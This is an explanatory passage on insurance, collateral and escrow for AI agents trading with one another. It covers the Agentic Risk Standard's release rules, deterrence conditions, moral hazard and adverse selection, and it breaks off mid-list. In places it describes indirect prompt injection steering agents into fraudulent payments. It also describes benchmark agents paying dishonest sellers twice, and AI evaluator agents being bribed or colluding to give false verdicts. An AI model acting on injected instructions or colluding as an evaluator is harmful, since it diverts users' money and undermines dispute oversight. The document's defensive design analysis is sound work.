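# Insurance and collateral as safeguards for AI agents that trade with one another: how they work and what simulations show

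## What are insurance and collateral meant to do when AI agents trade?

An AI agent is software, usually built on a language model, that takes actions such as payments or trades with little human input. Agents now buy data, place orders and take on jobs for one another, using money that belongs to people and firms, and they sometimes lose it. Insurance and collateral are two old ways of dealing with losses between strangers. In insurance, a third party agrees to pay for a loss in return for a premium. With collateral, the side that might cause the loss locks up an asset in advance and forfeits it if it fails. Researchers and companies have proposed both for trade between agents, often together with escrow, in which a third party holds a payment until the work arrives.

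A few roles recur in these proposals. The user, who can be a person or an agent acting for one, orders a job and may suffer a loss. The provider agent carries out the job for a fee. Each agent has an operator, the person or firm that runs it and owns the money it handles. An underwriter judges the risk of a job, sets the terms of cover and pays if the covered loss happens.

### What agents buy and sell

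Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, a study with the data firm Artemis, distinguishes two kinds of agentic commerce. In the first, an agent shops for a person, for example by booking a flight or managing a subscription, and the payment looks like any other card purchase. In the second, software pays other software, usually well under a dollar at a time, for a data lookup or computing power. These small purchases can form chains. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, describes an agent that buys market data from a second agent, has a third analyse a transaction, and pays another service to execute it.

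Agents can also haggle. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees received $100 each and let agents built on its Claude models buy and sell their belongings for them. Without human approval, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, for goods ranging from a snowboard to a bag of ping-pong balls.

It is hard to say how much AI agents trade outside experiments. The best-documented channel is x402, a protocol that lets software pay for a web request with a digital dollar token. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, counted 136.7 million x402 payments worth $44.1 million on one blockchain over 280 days. They classed about 85% of the payments as fictitious or as transfers within a cluster of linked wallets, and put genuine trade at between $188,000 and $20.3 million. Hodge (2026), in *Who’s Actually Paying?*, screened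 x402 payments on three blockchains and found that between 0.6% and 7.5% of $25.6 million in plausible commerce looked like the work of agents, though the test would miss an agent that keeps paying one service the same price. According to PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t* (2026), Visa's chief executive sees consumers using AI to shop but not yet letting it control payment. An insurer entering this market today would collect little in premiums and have little loss history to learn from.

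Most proposals for safeguards are therefore designed for a larger, future economy. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) call it a "sandbox economy", a set of linked digital markets where agents transact with one another. In one of their scenarios, an agent pays a nearby robot to do a task, and the robot pays a third agent to learn whether the price is fair. Such an economy can arise by design or by accident, and its boundary with the human economy can be more or less permeable. They expect an accidental, permeable one unless someone intervenes. This matters for insurance and collateral because a market's designer can require a deposit for entry, while a market that grew by accident may have no one to require it.

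### How a deal goes wrong

The simplest failure is non-delivery. The user pays for a report or a dataset, receives nothing or something useless, and loses only the fee.

A mistaken trade can cost far more, because the agent already holds the user's money. In February 2026, a trading bot called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a small tip to a stranger on X but transferred its entire holdings, worth about $250,000. It sent a thousand times the intended number of tokens, according to Sikder's *AI Crypto Bot "Accidentally" Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* (2026). An OpenAI employee had set up the bot days earlier with $50,000 and told it to "make no mistakes", according to Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026).

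Third parties can also cause losses, even when the user and the provider are both honest. An attacker can plant instructions in a web page or a shared database, and an agent that retrieves them may then authorise a fraudulent payment. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

Providers can also defraud buyers. Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026), in *Agent Money Benchmark*, gave 12 models real money and 80 purchasing tasks among simulated sellers, some of them dishonest. The agents paid again in 52 of 108 cases where a seller asked for a second payment for data they had already bought, and they accepted prices above the listed one in 60 of 343 cases. The exact rates deserve little weight because the budgets were tiny and each model had one try per task. The company behind the benchmark also runs the gateway through which the models worked. Still, the tricks were crude, and a buyer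 could have caught most of them by checking its own receipts and the price list.

Some losses fit none of these descriptions. Insurance and collateral need an event that an outsider can recognise as a failure, so they do not cover a bad bargain. One participant in Project Deal ended up with the same snowboard he already owned. Anthropic also compared a strong model with a weak one and found that the strong one sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and bought it for $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. The people with weaker agents did not notice their disadvantage. Nobody broke an agreement in either case, so there were no grounds for a claim.

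### Who pays when a good agent fails

Better models prevent many losses. In the test by Chen and colleagues, the three best models (Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra) each failed one of 80 payment tasks and made no payment or budget errors, while GPT-6 Luna passed only two of the 26 tasks built around dishonest dealing. An operator may gain more by switching from a weak model to a strong one than any insurance policy could repay. But weaker models will stay in use because they are cheaper. On the benchmark's research questions, computing cost $2.20 per question for Claude Fable 5.2 and 1.5 cents for GPT-6 Luna. Strong models also still make mistakes. At a rate of one failure in 80, an agent that made a thousand purchases a day would go wrong about twelve times daily.

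Training and testing can make a loss less likely, but a user about to hand over money also wants to know who will cover the loss if one occurs. Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026) call this the "guarantee gap" in *Quantifying Trust*. Improving the model can't close the gap, because who covers the loss is a matter of contract and law.

At present, users often bear the losses from their AI agents' trades. Finder reviewed the disclosures of five platforms that offer AI trading agents to retail customers, including Robinhood and Coinbase, and found that all five leave the risk of investment decisions with the customer. SIPC, which protects American brokerage accounts, covers up to $500,000 when a broker fails and assets go missing, but it does not cover trades the customer never intended.

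Card purchases are a partial exception. US credit card rules treat a payment as authorised if whoever made it had even apparent authority. According to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), this arguably includes an agent that went beyond its instructions. The cardholder can still dispute goods that did not arrive as agreed, and in practice the merchant then bears the loss. In *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, Lichtenberg (2026) writes that "Right now, nobody has to" pay the user back after a botched currency exchange. That is too strong for card purchases, but closer to the truth when money passes through a chain of agents paying other agents. Visa sees no settled way to reverse such payments.

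### The instruments, on a 100-dollar exchange

This example scales Lichtenberg's currency exchange down to $100, and the other figures are invented. A user wants Canadian dollars and agrees to pay a provider agent a $2 fee. The $100 is the principal, the user's own money handed over so the agent can do the job.

Escrow protects the $2 fee. A third party holds the fee, releases it to the agent once the Canadian dollars arrive, and otherwise returns it to the user. Escrow does not protect the $100 principal, because the agent must have that money before anyone can check the result.

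Collateral, also known as a bond or stake, gives more protection. The provider's side locks up, for example, $30 before it handles the principal. It gets the $30 back if the exchange succeeds and loses some or all of it if a covered failure occurs, which people in blockchain circles call slashing. Nobody has to find the provider afterwards, which is useful in a market where, as Hodge notes, most participants do not declare who owns an agent and nobody verifies the declarations that exist. But a $30 deposit leaves the user $70 short after a total loss, and a $100 deposit would tie up as much money as the job moves.

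Underwriting can fill the gap. The underwriter estimates how often the agent will fail and how much each failure will cost, then decides whether to offer cover and on what terms. Suppose it expects the agent to lose the whole $100 once in 100 jobs and never to lose part of it. The expected payout per job is 0.01 × $100, or $1, which is the fair premium. An underwriter that charged only $1 would spend all its income on claims, so it adds a loading for administration, reserve capital and profit. With a loading of 25 cents, the user pays $1.25.

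The contract can also leave part of the loss with the user. A deductible is the part of each loss that the user bears, and a coverage limit is the most that the underwriter will pay. If a smaller failure, such as a bad exchange rate, cost the user $8, the underwriter would pay nothing under a $10 deductible.

| Terms of cover | User receives after a total loss | Underwriter's net cost | Fair premium |
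|---|---|---|---|
| Full cover | $100 | $100 | $1.00 |
| $10 deductible | $90 | $90 | $0.90 |
| $10 deductible and $50 limit | $50 | $50 | $0.50 |
| Full cover, provider posts $30 collateral | $100 | $70 | $0.70 |

The last line shows why an underwriter may insist on collateral. The user gets the same amount, but the provider's forfeited $30 pays for part of it.

Insurance and collateral for AI agents have precedents, several of which Hua and colleagues list. A builder's client may ask for a performance bond, under which a surety company pays if the builder does not finish. Doctors and lawyers carry malpractice insurance. Derivatives traders deposit margin, a form of collateral, with a clearinghouse that stands between buyer and seller, so that if one trader defaults, the other does not bear the loss.

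### Three effects that come apart

A safeguard compensates the victim. In the example, the user gets $100 back if the money is available and whoever decides the claim accepts it.

Insurance may also keep risky agents out of the market. An agent that loses the principal once in five jobs has a fair premium of $20 on an exchange that earns a $2 fee, and hardly anyone would pay that. This works only if the underwriter can tell risky agents from reliable ones. If it cannot, and charges everyone the same average price, careful operators find the cover too expensive and risky ones buy most of it, which economists call adverse selection. Collateral is a blunter screen because it excludes any operator who cannot find $30, whether careful or careless.

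Finally, a safeguard may change behaviour. An operator who stands to lose $30 has a reason to add a receipt check or pay for a better model. Insurance may weaken that incentive, since people can take less care when someone else bears the loss (moral hazard). It is a separate question whether the agent itself acts differently when its operator's money is at stake.

Insurance and collateral can compensate victims, deter failures or drive out unreliable agents, and they can do one without the others. Suppose half the agents in a market lose the principal in 1% of jobs and the other half in 20%. If both halves do the same number of jobs, 10.5% of all jobs fail. If insurance then becomes compulsory and its price drives out the worse half, the failure rate drops to 1% even though no agent has become more careful. A falling failure rate therefore cannot by itself show whether agents improved or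 left. A compensation fund could reimburse every victim while the failure rate stayed at 10.5%, so reimbursement is not evidence of deterrence. A bond might deter most cheats and still leave the remaining victims with nothing, if the forfeited money went elsewhere.

### Who has proposed such safeguards

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper from December 2025, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues hope for all three effects. They argue that general intelligence might first appear in a network of agents with complementary skills, none of them generally intelligent alone. Safety would then depend on the rules of the market as well as on each model. Under one of their proposed rules, stake-based trust, an agent must deposit a bond in escrow before accepting a high-consequence task. If an independent AI overseer verifies that the agent acted maliciously or negligently, the bond goes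 automatically to an insurance pool or to the harmed party. They also want insurance to compensate victims and to reward safer development with lower premiums, and they would let insurers shut out agents that lack sufficient controls.

The paper proposes this design but does not test it. A bond paid into a pool may deter misconduct, but it compensates the victim only if the pool then pays out. The provider also loses the bond only for malice or negligence, so if the currency agent misread a rate despite every reasonable precaution, the provider would get the bond back. By contrast, collateral as Hua and colleagues define it is forfeited whenever a covered failure occurs, regardless of who was to blame. The design also depends on the overseer reaching the right verdict, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that AI judges themselves need protection against manipulation.

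Engineers have started with narrower safeguards. The blockchain security company OpenZeppelin (2026) describes ERC-8183, an emerging standard for holding payments for agents' jobs in escrow on the Ethereum blockchain. The Agentic Risk Standard, which Hua and colleagues proposed in April 2026, adds collateral from the provider and optional underwriting for jobs in which the agent handles the user's funds.

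## How would a protected deal between agents work, step by step?

The Agentic Risk Standard (ARS) is a set of rules for holding, releasing and refunding money when an AI agent carries out a job. Hua and colleagues, from Microsoft Research, Google DeepMind, Columbia, Stanford and two startups, published it with open-source code. The rules set out which messages the parties exchange, in what order, and which payments follow. Each underwriter decides how to estimate risk and what to charge. So far the evidence for the design comes from a simulation, not from live deals.

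### Two kinds of job

The protection a job needs depends on whether the user must hand over money before anyone can check the result. The user doesn't have to for a slide deck, a piece of music or a written report, so they can lose only the fee, and escrow is enough. Hua and colleagues call these fee-only jobs.

Currency exchanges and trades are fund-involving jobs, meaning the provider agent needs the user's money in advance to carry them out. For these jobs, ARS adds optional underwriting, and the underwriter may ask the provider for collateral.

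In a fund-involving job, the fee sits in escrow while the provider holds the principal. The two are refunded under different conditions, so the user can get the fee back and still lose the principal.

### Agreeing on the job

In the paper's running example, a user named Andy tells his assistant agent to change $10 into Canadian dollars by a deadline. The prices are illustrative, since few people would pay $2.20 to change $10.

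In the request phase, the assistant describes the task and offers a fee of 50 cents, payable on success. In the negotiation phase, the provider asks for $2 and the assistant accepts. Both sides then sign an agreement that covers the task, the fee, who holds the money, the test for success, and the deadlines for delivery, claims and disputes.

Software computes a hash of the agreement, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. Every later message must carry that code, so neither side can switch to a different version of the terms. The terms can still be incomplete, however. Andy's request gives an amount, an account and a deadline, but no minimum exchange rate. Unless the parties add one, a conversion at a terrible rate could count as a success.

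### Releasing the principal

The transaction phase starts when the assistant locks the $2 fee in escrow. The provider asks the underwriter to support the release of Andy's $10. The underwriter can refuse, but in the example it approves, for a premium of 20 cents and $1 of collateral. Andy approves the premium himself, and the provider locks up the $1 of collateral.

The $10 still cannot move until the right parties have signed. If a human placed the order directly, the signature of either that human or the underwriter is enough. If an assistant placed it, the assistant must sign, and so must either the human or the underwriter. Hua and colleagues write the rule as:

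ReleaseAuth = A ∧ (U ∨ H)

Here A means that the assistant has signed, U that the underwriter has, and H that the human has. The symbol ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". When there is no assistant, A counts as true. A second condition concerns cover:

ReleaseReady = ReleaseAuth ∧ (CoverageBound ∨ OverrideAck)

CoverageBound becomes true when the underwriter has approved the job and the user has paid the premium. OverrideAck becomes true when a human has signed a statement accepting the full risk of going ahead without cover.

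An underwriter's signature alone can release a human user's money, but the second condition always requires a human decision, either to pay the premium or to accept the risk. An assistant that an attacker has hijacked therefore cannot send the $10 by itself. This is a reasonable precaution. *Security and Privacy Considerations*, the security notes for Google's AP2 payment protocol, assumes that nobody can feasibly prevent prompt injection, so every agent is a potential attacker. The drawback is that a person must act on every job that involves funds, which would not suit an agent that makes thousands of such deals a day.

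The CoverageBound formula also omits collateral. A developer who implemented it literally would give Andy cover as soon as he paid, even if the provider then refused to post its dollar. The paper's table of states closes this gap by sending any refusal back to a human for a decision.

### How the job ends

Once the provider has the $10, it makes the exchange through a bank and submits the receipt. In the evaluation phase, an evaluator checks the receipt against the agreement and records a pass or a fail. That result determines the payments, and the job closes.

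If the exchange succeeded, the provider receives its $2 fee and gets its collateral back. The underwriter keeps the 20 cents.

Suppose instead that the provider lost the whole $10 in a way the policy covers. Escrow returns the $2 fee to Andy, who files a claim with his evidence. The underwriter pays him the smaller of the loss and the coverage limit. The provider forfeits its $1, which offsets part of the underwriter's cost.

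The provider might also refuse to post collateral. Andy can then cancel, and the agreement determines whether he gets his premium back. Or he can sign the override and go ahead uncovered. If the $10 then disappears, he recovers only his fee.

The table assumes a coverage limit of at least $10, no deductible, and no premium for a user who goes ahead without coverage. It leaves out the provider's running costs.

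| Outcome | Andy | Provider agent | Underwriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success with cover | Pays $2.20 for the exchange | Gains $2 | Gains $0.20 |
| Total loss with cover | Loses $0.20 | Loses $1 | Loses $8.80 |
| Success without cover | Pays $2 for the exchange | Gains $2 | No change |
| Total loss without cover | Loses $10 | No change | No change |

The underwriter has $9 of its own at risk, so a 20-cent premium covers the expected payout only if total losses occur in fewer than about one job in 45. The collateral does little to discourage theft, because a provider that kept Andy's $10 and forfeited its $1 would still gain $9, compared with the $2 it could earn honestly.

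If the job fails in a way the policy does not list, Andy gets his fee back but no compensation for the principal, and the provider recovers its collateral. Despite their general definition of collateral, Hua and colleagues let the parties limit forfeiture to particular breaches, such as an unauthorised transfer, so the provider can keep its collateral even after some covered failures.

### The systems underneath

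ARS does not establish that Andy authorised the deal, and it does not carry money between accounts. It relies on other systems for both.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) handles authorization. Under its *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a user signs two digital documents: a checkout mandate for what the agent may buy and a payment mandate for how it may pay. If the user is present, they approve the exact purchase. Otherwise, they sign a set of limits in advance, and the agent can complete any purchase within those limits.

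Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google, provides proof of that authorization. It can show a merchant the order details and a payment network the payment details, without revealing everything to either. Kaushik, the chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, says AP2 defines what the user consented to and Verifiable Intent provides evidence of that consent. Google and Mastercard have contributed AP2 and Verifiable Intent to the alliance.

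These records would help settle whether an agent exceeded its instructions, but they would not get Andy's money back if the agent lost $10 on an exchange he had authorised. The AP2 specification explains how to check mandates and receipts as evidence in a dispute, but it leaves resolving the dispute to others. In the combined design, the authorisation check comes first, and the ARS rules for escrow, collateral and claims apply afterwards.

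The money could move over x402, a protocol for paying for web requests. x402's *Payment Schemes* lists three options: a fixed price, a charge based on actual use up to a maximum, and a batch option for many small payments. None of them makes payment depend on the quality of the work. According to Cloudflare, the intermediary that processes an x402 payment, called a facilitator, checks and transmits the transaction but does not hold the funds.

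Hua and colleagues therefore describe x402 as a way to execute payments and "not an escrow standard". That description now needs qualifying, because x402's batch option places a buyer's money in escrow and draws on it for repeated purchases. In May 2026 the project also accepted *Add authCapture scheme specification* (A1igator, 2026), which proposes an optional scheme that can hold a payment until an authorised party captures it or returns it. When another developer asked during the review how anyone would decide whether a buyer deserved a refund, A1igator replied that this would depend on the implementation. So x402 can now hold money for a job, but whoever builds on it still has to supply the rules for a failed job, and neither scheme insures the principal.

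IETF's *PACT* (2026), a draft that individual contributors submitted to the internet's main standards body, also notes that none of the related specifications settles "who owes whom, and how much, when the work is wrong". PACT would write liability into the signed contract. ARS may be adopted on x402 more easily than most proposals because t54 Labs, the startup that hosts its code, is one of the x402 Foundation's 40 members, alongside Visa, Mastercard and Stripe (Linux Foundation, 2026). But membership does not commit any of these companies to using ARS.

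### Who decides that a job failed?

Under ARS, a given verdict always leads to the same payments. This makes the outcome predictable, but a wrong verdict sends the money to the wrong party. A currency exchange is easy to check because a bank receipt shows the amount and the time. Deciding whether a market report is good enough to pay for takes judgement, and the evaluator may be another AI agent.

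Every party in Andy's deal could profit from a false verdict. If the provider lost the $10, a false pass would give the provider $3, from its fee and returned collateral, and save the underwriter $9. If the exchange succeeded, a false fail would give Andy $12, from getting his fee back and a $10 payout, on top of his Canadian dollars. None of the three should choose the evaluator alone, but ARS leaves the choice to each deployment.

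*SoK*, a survey of security in agentic commerce (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), examines this weakness in escrow systems that use evaluator agents. A compromised evaluator could routinely approve fraudulent work or reject good work. A provider could bribe an evaluator, or one person could secretly control both. An attacker could also register many evaluators under different names to raise the odds that the system picks one of them.

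Mao and colleagues suggest making evaluators post a bond that they forfeit for misconduct. The bond would have to be large compared with what a false verdict is worth, and an evaluator that judges many jobs at once could collect many bribes while risking only one bond. Proving that the evaluator cheated also requires a second, more trustworthy judge. Mao and colleagues also suggest randomly chosen committees and monitoring for unusual patterns of approval. A committee offers less protection if its members all run on the same language model, because one attack could then fool all of them. Mao and colleagues raise this problem for groups of agents that jointly approve payments, but it applies equally to committees of evaluators.

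No one knows how often evaluators cheat. Mao and colleagues describe 12 attacks and place collusion over escrow among the three more speculative ones. As direct support for it, they list two protocol documents but no recorded theft. But they also count selecting evaluators and preventing collusion among the field's unsolved problems.

An honest evaluator can still be wrong, so users need a way to contest a verdict. IETF's *ADRP* (2026), another individual draft, separates disputes over whether records are authentic, which software can check, from disputes over what the work was supposed to be. The operator would name a pool of arbiters when deploying the agent. Only the people or firms behind the agents could file a dispute, they would pay a fee to file, and silence would count as approval. These rules would keep most cases away from an arbiter, but they would also disadvantage users who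 discover a fault late or lose less than the filing fee.

Like ARS, IETF's *VCAP* (2026), a separate draft for escrow between agents, depends on a trusted judge. Payment waits until an independent verifier confirms delivery. Hua and colleagues think the main obstacle for ARS is estimating risk rather than the mechanics of settlement. Their simulation cannot show whether evaluating the work is also an obstacle, because it assumes that the true outcome of every job becomes known.

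### Harms without an agreed price

An underwriter can promise compensation only for losses that the contract can express in money. Hua and colleagues think contracts can do this for unauthorised transfers, botched trades, undelivered work and leaked credentials whose misuse has a measurable cost. They set aside false or biased answers, defamation, breaches of privacy and psychological harm because there is no agreed way to price them. Before an underwriter could cover these harms, researchers would have to find measurable stand-ins that the parties could write into a contract and check afterwards.

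Some losses that are easy to price also go uncovered. Hua and colleagues treat tax filing as a fee-only job because the user gives the agent no funds, but they also warn that a filing error can lead to penalties, audits and legal disputes. Under escrow alone, the user would recover the fee for a bad tax return but still owe the penalty. The same problem arises when a coding agent causes an outage at a client's business. To cover these cases, an underwriter would have to insure the consequences of the work, which have no natural limit like Andy's $10.

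## When does money at stake make an agent behave better?

Collateral deters cheating when a provider expects to lose more by cheating than it would gain. In their economics dictionary survey *law, public enforcement of*, Polinsky and Shavell (2008) trace this reasoning to Jeremy Bentham in 1789 and its modern revival to Gary Becker in 1968. Bentham and Becker were writing about people, who can weigh the gain from an offence against the penalty and the chance of getting caught. The simplest version for AI agents treats a provider agent and its operator as a single decision-maker that cares only about average profit.

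### The deterrence condition

Let G be the provider's gain from cheating, p the chance that someone detects and proves it, S the collateral, and V the profit from future business that the provider would lose if exposed. A cheat gains G whatever happens and loses S + V with probability p. Cheating therefore does not pay if:

p × (S + V) > G

Suppose a provider could gain $40 by cheating, has future business worth $10, and faces a one-half chance of detection. Then S + V must exceed $80, so the collateral must exceed $70. A deposit of $40, equal to the gain, would not be enough, because the cheat would expect to lose only half of $50. The required deposit changes a good deal with the circumstances:

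| Situation | Collateral must exceed |
|---|---|
| Gain $40, future business $10, detection one half | $70 |
| Same, but detection also reverses the gain | $30 |
| Same, but the chance of detection is one in ten | $390 |
| Same, but one honest job in ten also draws a guilty verdict | $90 |
| Same, but the provider can return under a new name for free | $80 |

Whether a cheating provider keeps the gain depends on the kind of job. Under the Agentic Risk Standard, escrow can return a fee to the user, but not money the provider has already taken out of the user's $100. *ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026), a proposal for catching false reports in supply chains, derives both versions of the condition and recommends the stricter one for any system that cannot recover the gain. It also covers collusion. If two providers split the $40, each gains $20, and a $30 deposit from each is enough to deter them. But if working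 together also halves the chance of detection, the required deposit rises back to $70 each.

The figure for rare detection shows the trade-off that interested Becker. An authority can save money by checking less often and raising fines enough to keep the average penalty the same. For agents, this would mean few audits and very large deposits. This approach stops working when the chance of detection is close to zero, as it may be for some kinds of cheating. *AgentCity* (2026), a design for governing economies of agents, uses a different chance of detection for each kind of attack and level of checking. For manipulation of timing, the chance ranges from about zero under the weakest checks to more than 90% under the strongest. These figures are inputs to a model, not measurements, but they show why a market can't set one deposit for everything an agent might do.

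False accusations weaken deterrence too, because a provider that may lose its deposit anyway has less reason to stay honest. Deterrence depends on the gap between a cheating provider's chance of losing its deposit and an honest provider's. *BE-CTDE* (2026), which adds deposits to a system of learning agents, proves a condition of this form. In the example, a 10% rate of false verdicts raises the required collateral only from $70 to $90. But an honest provider would then expect to lose $9 of its deposit on every job, so no provider would accept the work for a $2 fee.

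Locking up money also has a cost. If an operator could earn 10% a year elsewhere, tying up $80 for three months costs it $2, the whole fee. In the model in *Tempting the Agent* (2026), a larger deposit does not widen the range of cases in which cheating is profitable, as long as honest work remains profitable after this cost. Once the cost exceeds the fee, that result no longer holds, and a larger deposit could make cheating more attractive. This problem may arise when a deposit stays locked through a long dispute period, but not when the provider gets it back within minutes.

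### New names and empty accounts

A provider can escape a penalty by disappearing or by having no assets to take. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, call these the disappearing defendant and the judgment-proof defendant, and criticize earlier work for conflating them. The distinction also matters for AI agents because the two problems have different remedies.

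An agent can easily disappear. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) describes agents that issue their own identities as soon as they start running. If an agent that cheats can return under a new name and find work on the same terms, it loses no future business when it is caught. V then falls to zero, and collateral has to provide all of the deterrence.

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models how free name changes affect a market where strangers meet repeatedly and can cooperate or cheat. If names are permanent, people cooperate because others punish known cheats. When anyone can change names freely, a cheat looks exactly like a newcomer, so regulars protect themselves by treating newcomers badly until they have "paid their dues". Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does significantly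 better. If newcomers replace a tenth of the players each round, treating them this way loses about 5% of the value of full cooperation.

*A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026) applies dues to a proposed network in which strangers' computers run AI models for pay. Each worker's unpaid earnings serve as its collateral. The network checks some jobs by repeating them, and it checks workers with little collateral most often. A worker caught cheating loses its accumulated earnings. It can rejoin for free, but it starts with no collateral and is checked heavily. The paper calculates that a new worker doing 200 jobs a day would go through about 16 checks before its collateral reached the full amount, while one doing 20,000 a day would go through about 26. A new worker's deposit for its first job could be as small as a ninth of one payment.

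This is cheap because a cheat can gain little from any one job and because another computer can repeat the work to check it. An agent that exchanges currency meets neither condition. It holds $100 of someone else's money for a $2 fee, and nobody can rerun the trade to see what should have happened.

Friedman and Resnick also considered charging an entry fee for every new name. A fee high enough to deter rich players shuts out poor ones, and the best compromise often excludes some poor players without deterring the richest. They preferred a certificate that each person can obtain only once per market, which an intermediary can issue without learning which pseudonym the person uses. With AI agents, such a certificate would have to belong to the operator, since an operator can create any number of agents.

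A permanent name doesn't help if its owner has no money. Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 in assets who might cause $100,000 of harm. They will treat the accident as if it cost $30,000, because nobody can collect the rest. They will take too little care, and may take up an activity that causes more harm than it is worth. They also have little reason to buy liability insurance, since 70% of the premium for full cover would pay for losses they would otherwise escape. An operator that runs its agent through a company with $30 in the bank has the same incentives.

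Collateral deals with part of this problem, because even a bankrupt or absent provider loses its deposit. But an operator with only $30 cannot lose $100, so requiring a $100 deposit would just exclude that operator from the market.

Xu suggests letting agents without assets pledge their reputation instead. But the deterrence condition already counts reputation in V, so pledging it adds nothing, and the pledge is worthless if the agent can change its name. A pledged reputation also can't be used to compensate a victim.

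### Insurance and care

Many losses involve no cheating. For example, the operator of the trading bot that sent $250,000 to a stranger gained nothing by it. Accidents like this depend mainly on how much an operator spends to prevent them, and insurance can reduce that spending through moral hazard. Parra and Winter (2023) explain in *Optimal Insurance Contracts under Moral Hazard* that this happens because the insured party pays the whole cost of a precaution, while the insurer gets some of the benefit.

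Suppose an operator trades with its own money. It can pay $3 per job for a second model to review each trade, which cuts the chance of a $100 loss from 10% to 4%. The table leaves out any fixed premium, because the operator pays that whether or not it buys the review.

| Arrangement | Expected cost without care | Expected cost with care | Does care pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $10 | $3 + $4 = $7 | Yes |
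| Full cover, fixed premium | $0 | $3 | No |
| $40 deductible, fixed premium | $4 | $3 + $1.60 = $4.60 | No |
| $60 deductible, fixed premium | $6 | $3 + $2.40 = $5.40 | Yes |
| Full cover, premium reflects care | $10 | $3 + $4 = $7 | Yes |

With a deductible of D, a $3 review saves the operator 6% of D on average, so it is worth buying only if 0.06 × D is greater than $3, which means a deductible above $50. A smaller deductible leaves the operator with some of the loss but does not give it enough reason to buy the review. Full cover at a fixed price does not help the operator either, because the insurer will expect to pay out $10 per job and charge at least that, while a careful operator could have covered both the review and the expected losses for $7.

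Parra and Winter report that a deductible is the best contract when care changes only how often losses happen. When care changes how large losses are, they find that the best contract covers small losses in full and large ones in part, roughly the opposite of a deductible. Reviewing each trade mostly prevents losses, so a deductible suits it. A spending cap limits the size of losses, so an insurer that wanted operators to set sensible caps would leave them with a share of the biggest losses.

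The same arithmetic applies to collateral when the user holds the insurance and the provider decides how much care to take. If the provider forfeits its deposit after every loss, the deposit must exceed $50 to make the review worthwhile, so the $30 deposit from the currency example would be too small. If the provider forfeits its deposit only when it skipped the review, any deposit above $30 is enough, because doing the review removes the whole 10% risk of forfeiture instead of cutting it to 4%. Shavell found the same advantage for fault-based liability in general. This favours the bond that Tomašev and colleagues propose, which a provider loses only for malice or negligence. But somebody then has to determine whether the provider was careful, which is harder than confirming that a loss occurred.

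An insurer that can observe care can do better by charging $4 to an operator that runs the review and $10 to one that doesn't. Spending $3 on the review then saves the operator $6, even with full cover. This only works if the insurer inspects reliably. If it offered everyone the $4 price and caught only half of those who skipped the review, skipping would cost $7 on average. A careful operator also pays $7, counting the review, so the incentive would disappear.

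Liability insurance can make an operator with few assets more careful. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, considers someone with $100,000 in assets who might cause $1 million of harm. Without insurance, cutting the chance of an accident by a tenth of a percentage point saves that person $100 in expected liability. With $500,000 of cover and a premium that falls as the person takes more care, the same reduction saves $500. If the insurer cannot observe care, cover weakens the incentive to be careful.

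It is unclear which case AI agents will fall into. Software keeps logs, and an insurer can read an agent's settings far more easily than it can tell whether a driver is paying attention. But an operator can switch to a cheaper model right after an inspection. Insurers often deal with hidden behaviour by raising premiums after a claim. In a simple model, Parra and Winter show that this encourages care only if the insurer can learn something lasting about the customer from the claims record. That may not be possible with an AI agent, because its operator can replace the model that produced the record.

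### When the insurer cannot tell agents apart

Adverse selection concerns who buys cover, while moral hazard concerns what an operator does after buying it. In the market described earlier, half the agents lose $100 on 1% of jobs and the other half lose it on 20%. A premium of $10.50 per job, the average expected loss, would drive away most of the reliable agents and leave the insurer mostly with customers who cost it $20 per job.

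In *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*, Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976) showed that competing insurers cannot settle on one contract for both safe and risky customers, because a rival could always attract only the safe ones by offering slightly less cover at a lower price. In the only stable outcome, risky customers buy full cover at a high price and safe ones buy partial cover at a low price. Deductibles separate the two groups because a $50 deductible costs the reliable agent 50 cents per job on average and the unreliable one $10. Safe customers cannot get the full cover they want at a fair price, and their loss does not benefit the risky ones.

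Rothschild and Stiglitz's model sometimes has no stable outcome, particularly when risky customers are few. Stiglitz, Yun and Kosenko later found that a stable outcome always exists if insurers and customers can choose what information to disclose. The original model also assumes that customers know their own risk. An operator that has just deployed a new agent may not know its failure rate, and an insurer that covers thousands of similar agents may well have a better estimate.

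### Insured Agents

*Insured Agents* (Hu and Chen, 2026), a paper presented at the multi-agent systems conference AAMAS, tries to combine collateral and insurance in one mechanism. A provider agent pays a premium to an insurer, which may itself be an agent, instead of finding its own collateral. The insurer posts a stake for the provider and loses it if the provider misbehaves. In return, the provider lets the insurer read its private logs, which may be kept in protected hardware so that nobody else can see them. The provider may also post its own deductible, which the insurer can seize.

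Several insurers can share the work of assessing an agent's risk. One might test whether an attacker can manipulate the model, while another checks the limits on the agent's wallet. A master insurer would then rely on these insurers' certificates when it posts the final stake. Hu and Chen expect competition to reward insurers that judge risk well, because each has its own capital to lose.

They support the design with a game in four stages:

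1. The agent acts honestly or misbehaves. Misbehaviour earns it G and costs the user L.
2. The user files a claim or does nothing.
3. The insurer inspects the logs, then pays or refuses.
4. If the insurer refuses, the user drops the claim or escalates it. On escalation, both sides post a bond B, and a verifier decides. The loser forfeits its bond and pays the verifier's fee F.

Hu and Chen's theorem concerns a stable outcome in which the agent is honest, the insurer pays every valid claim and rejects every invalid one, and the user escalates only valid claims. Such an outcome exists, they argue, if three conditions hold:

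- Access to justice: 2L + B > F
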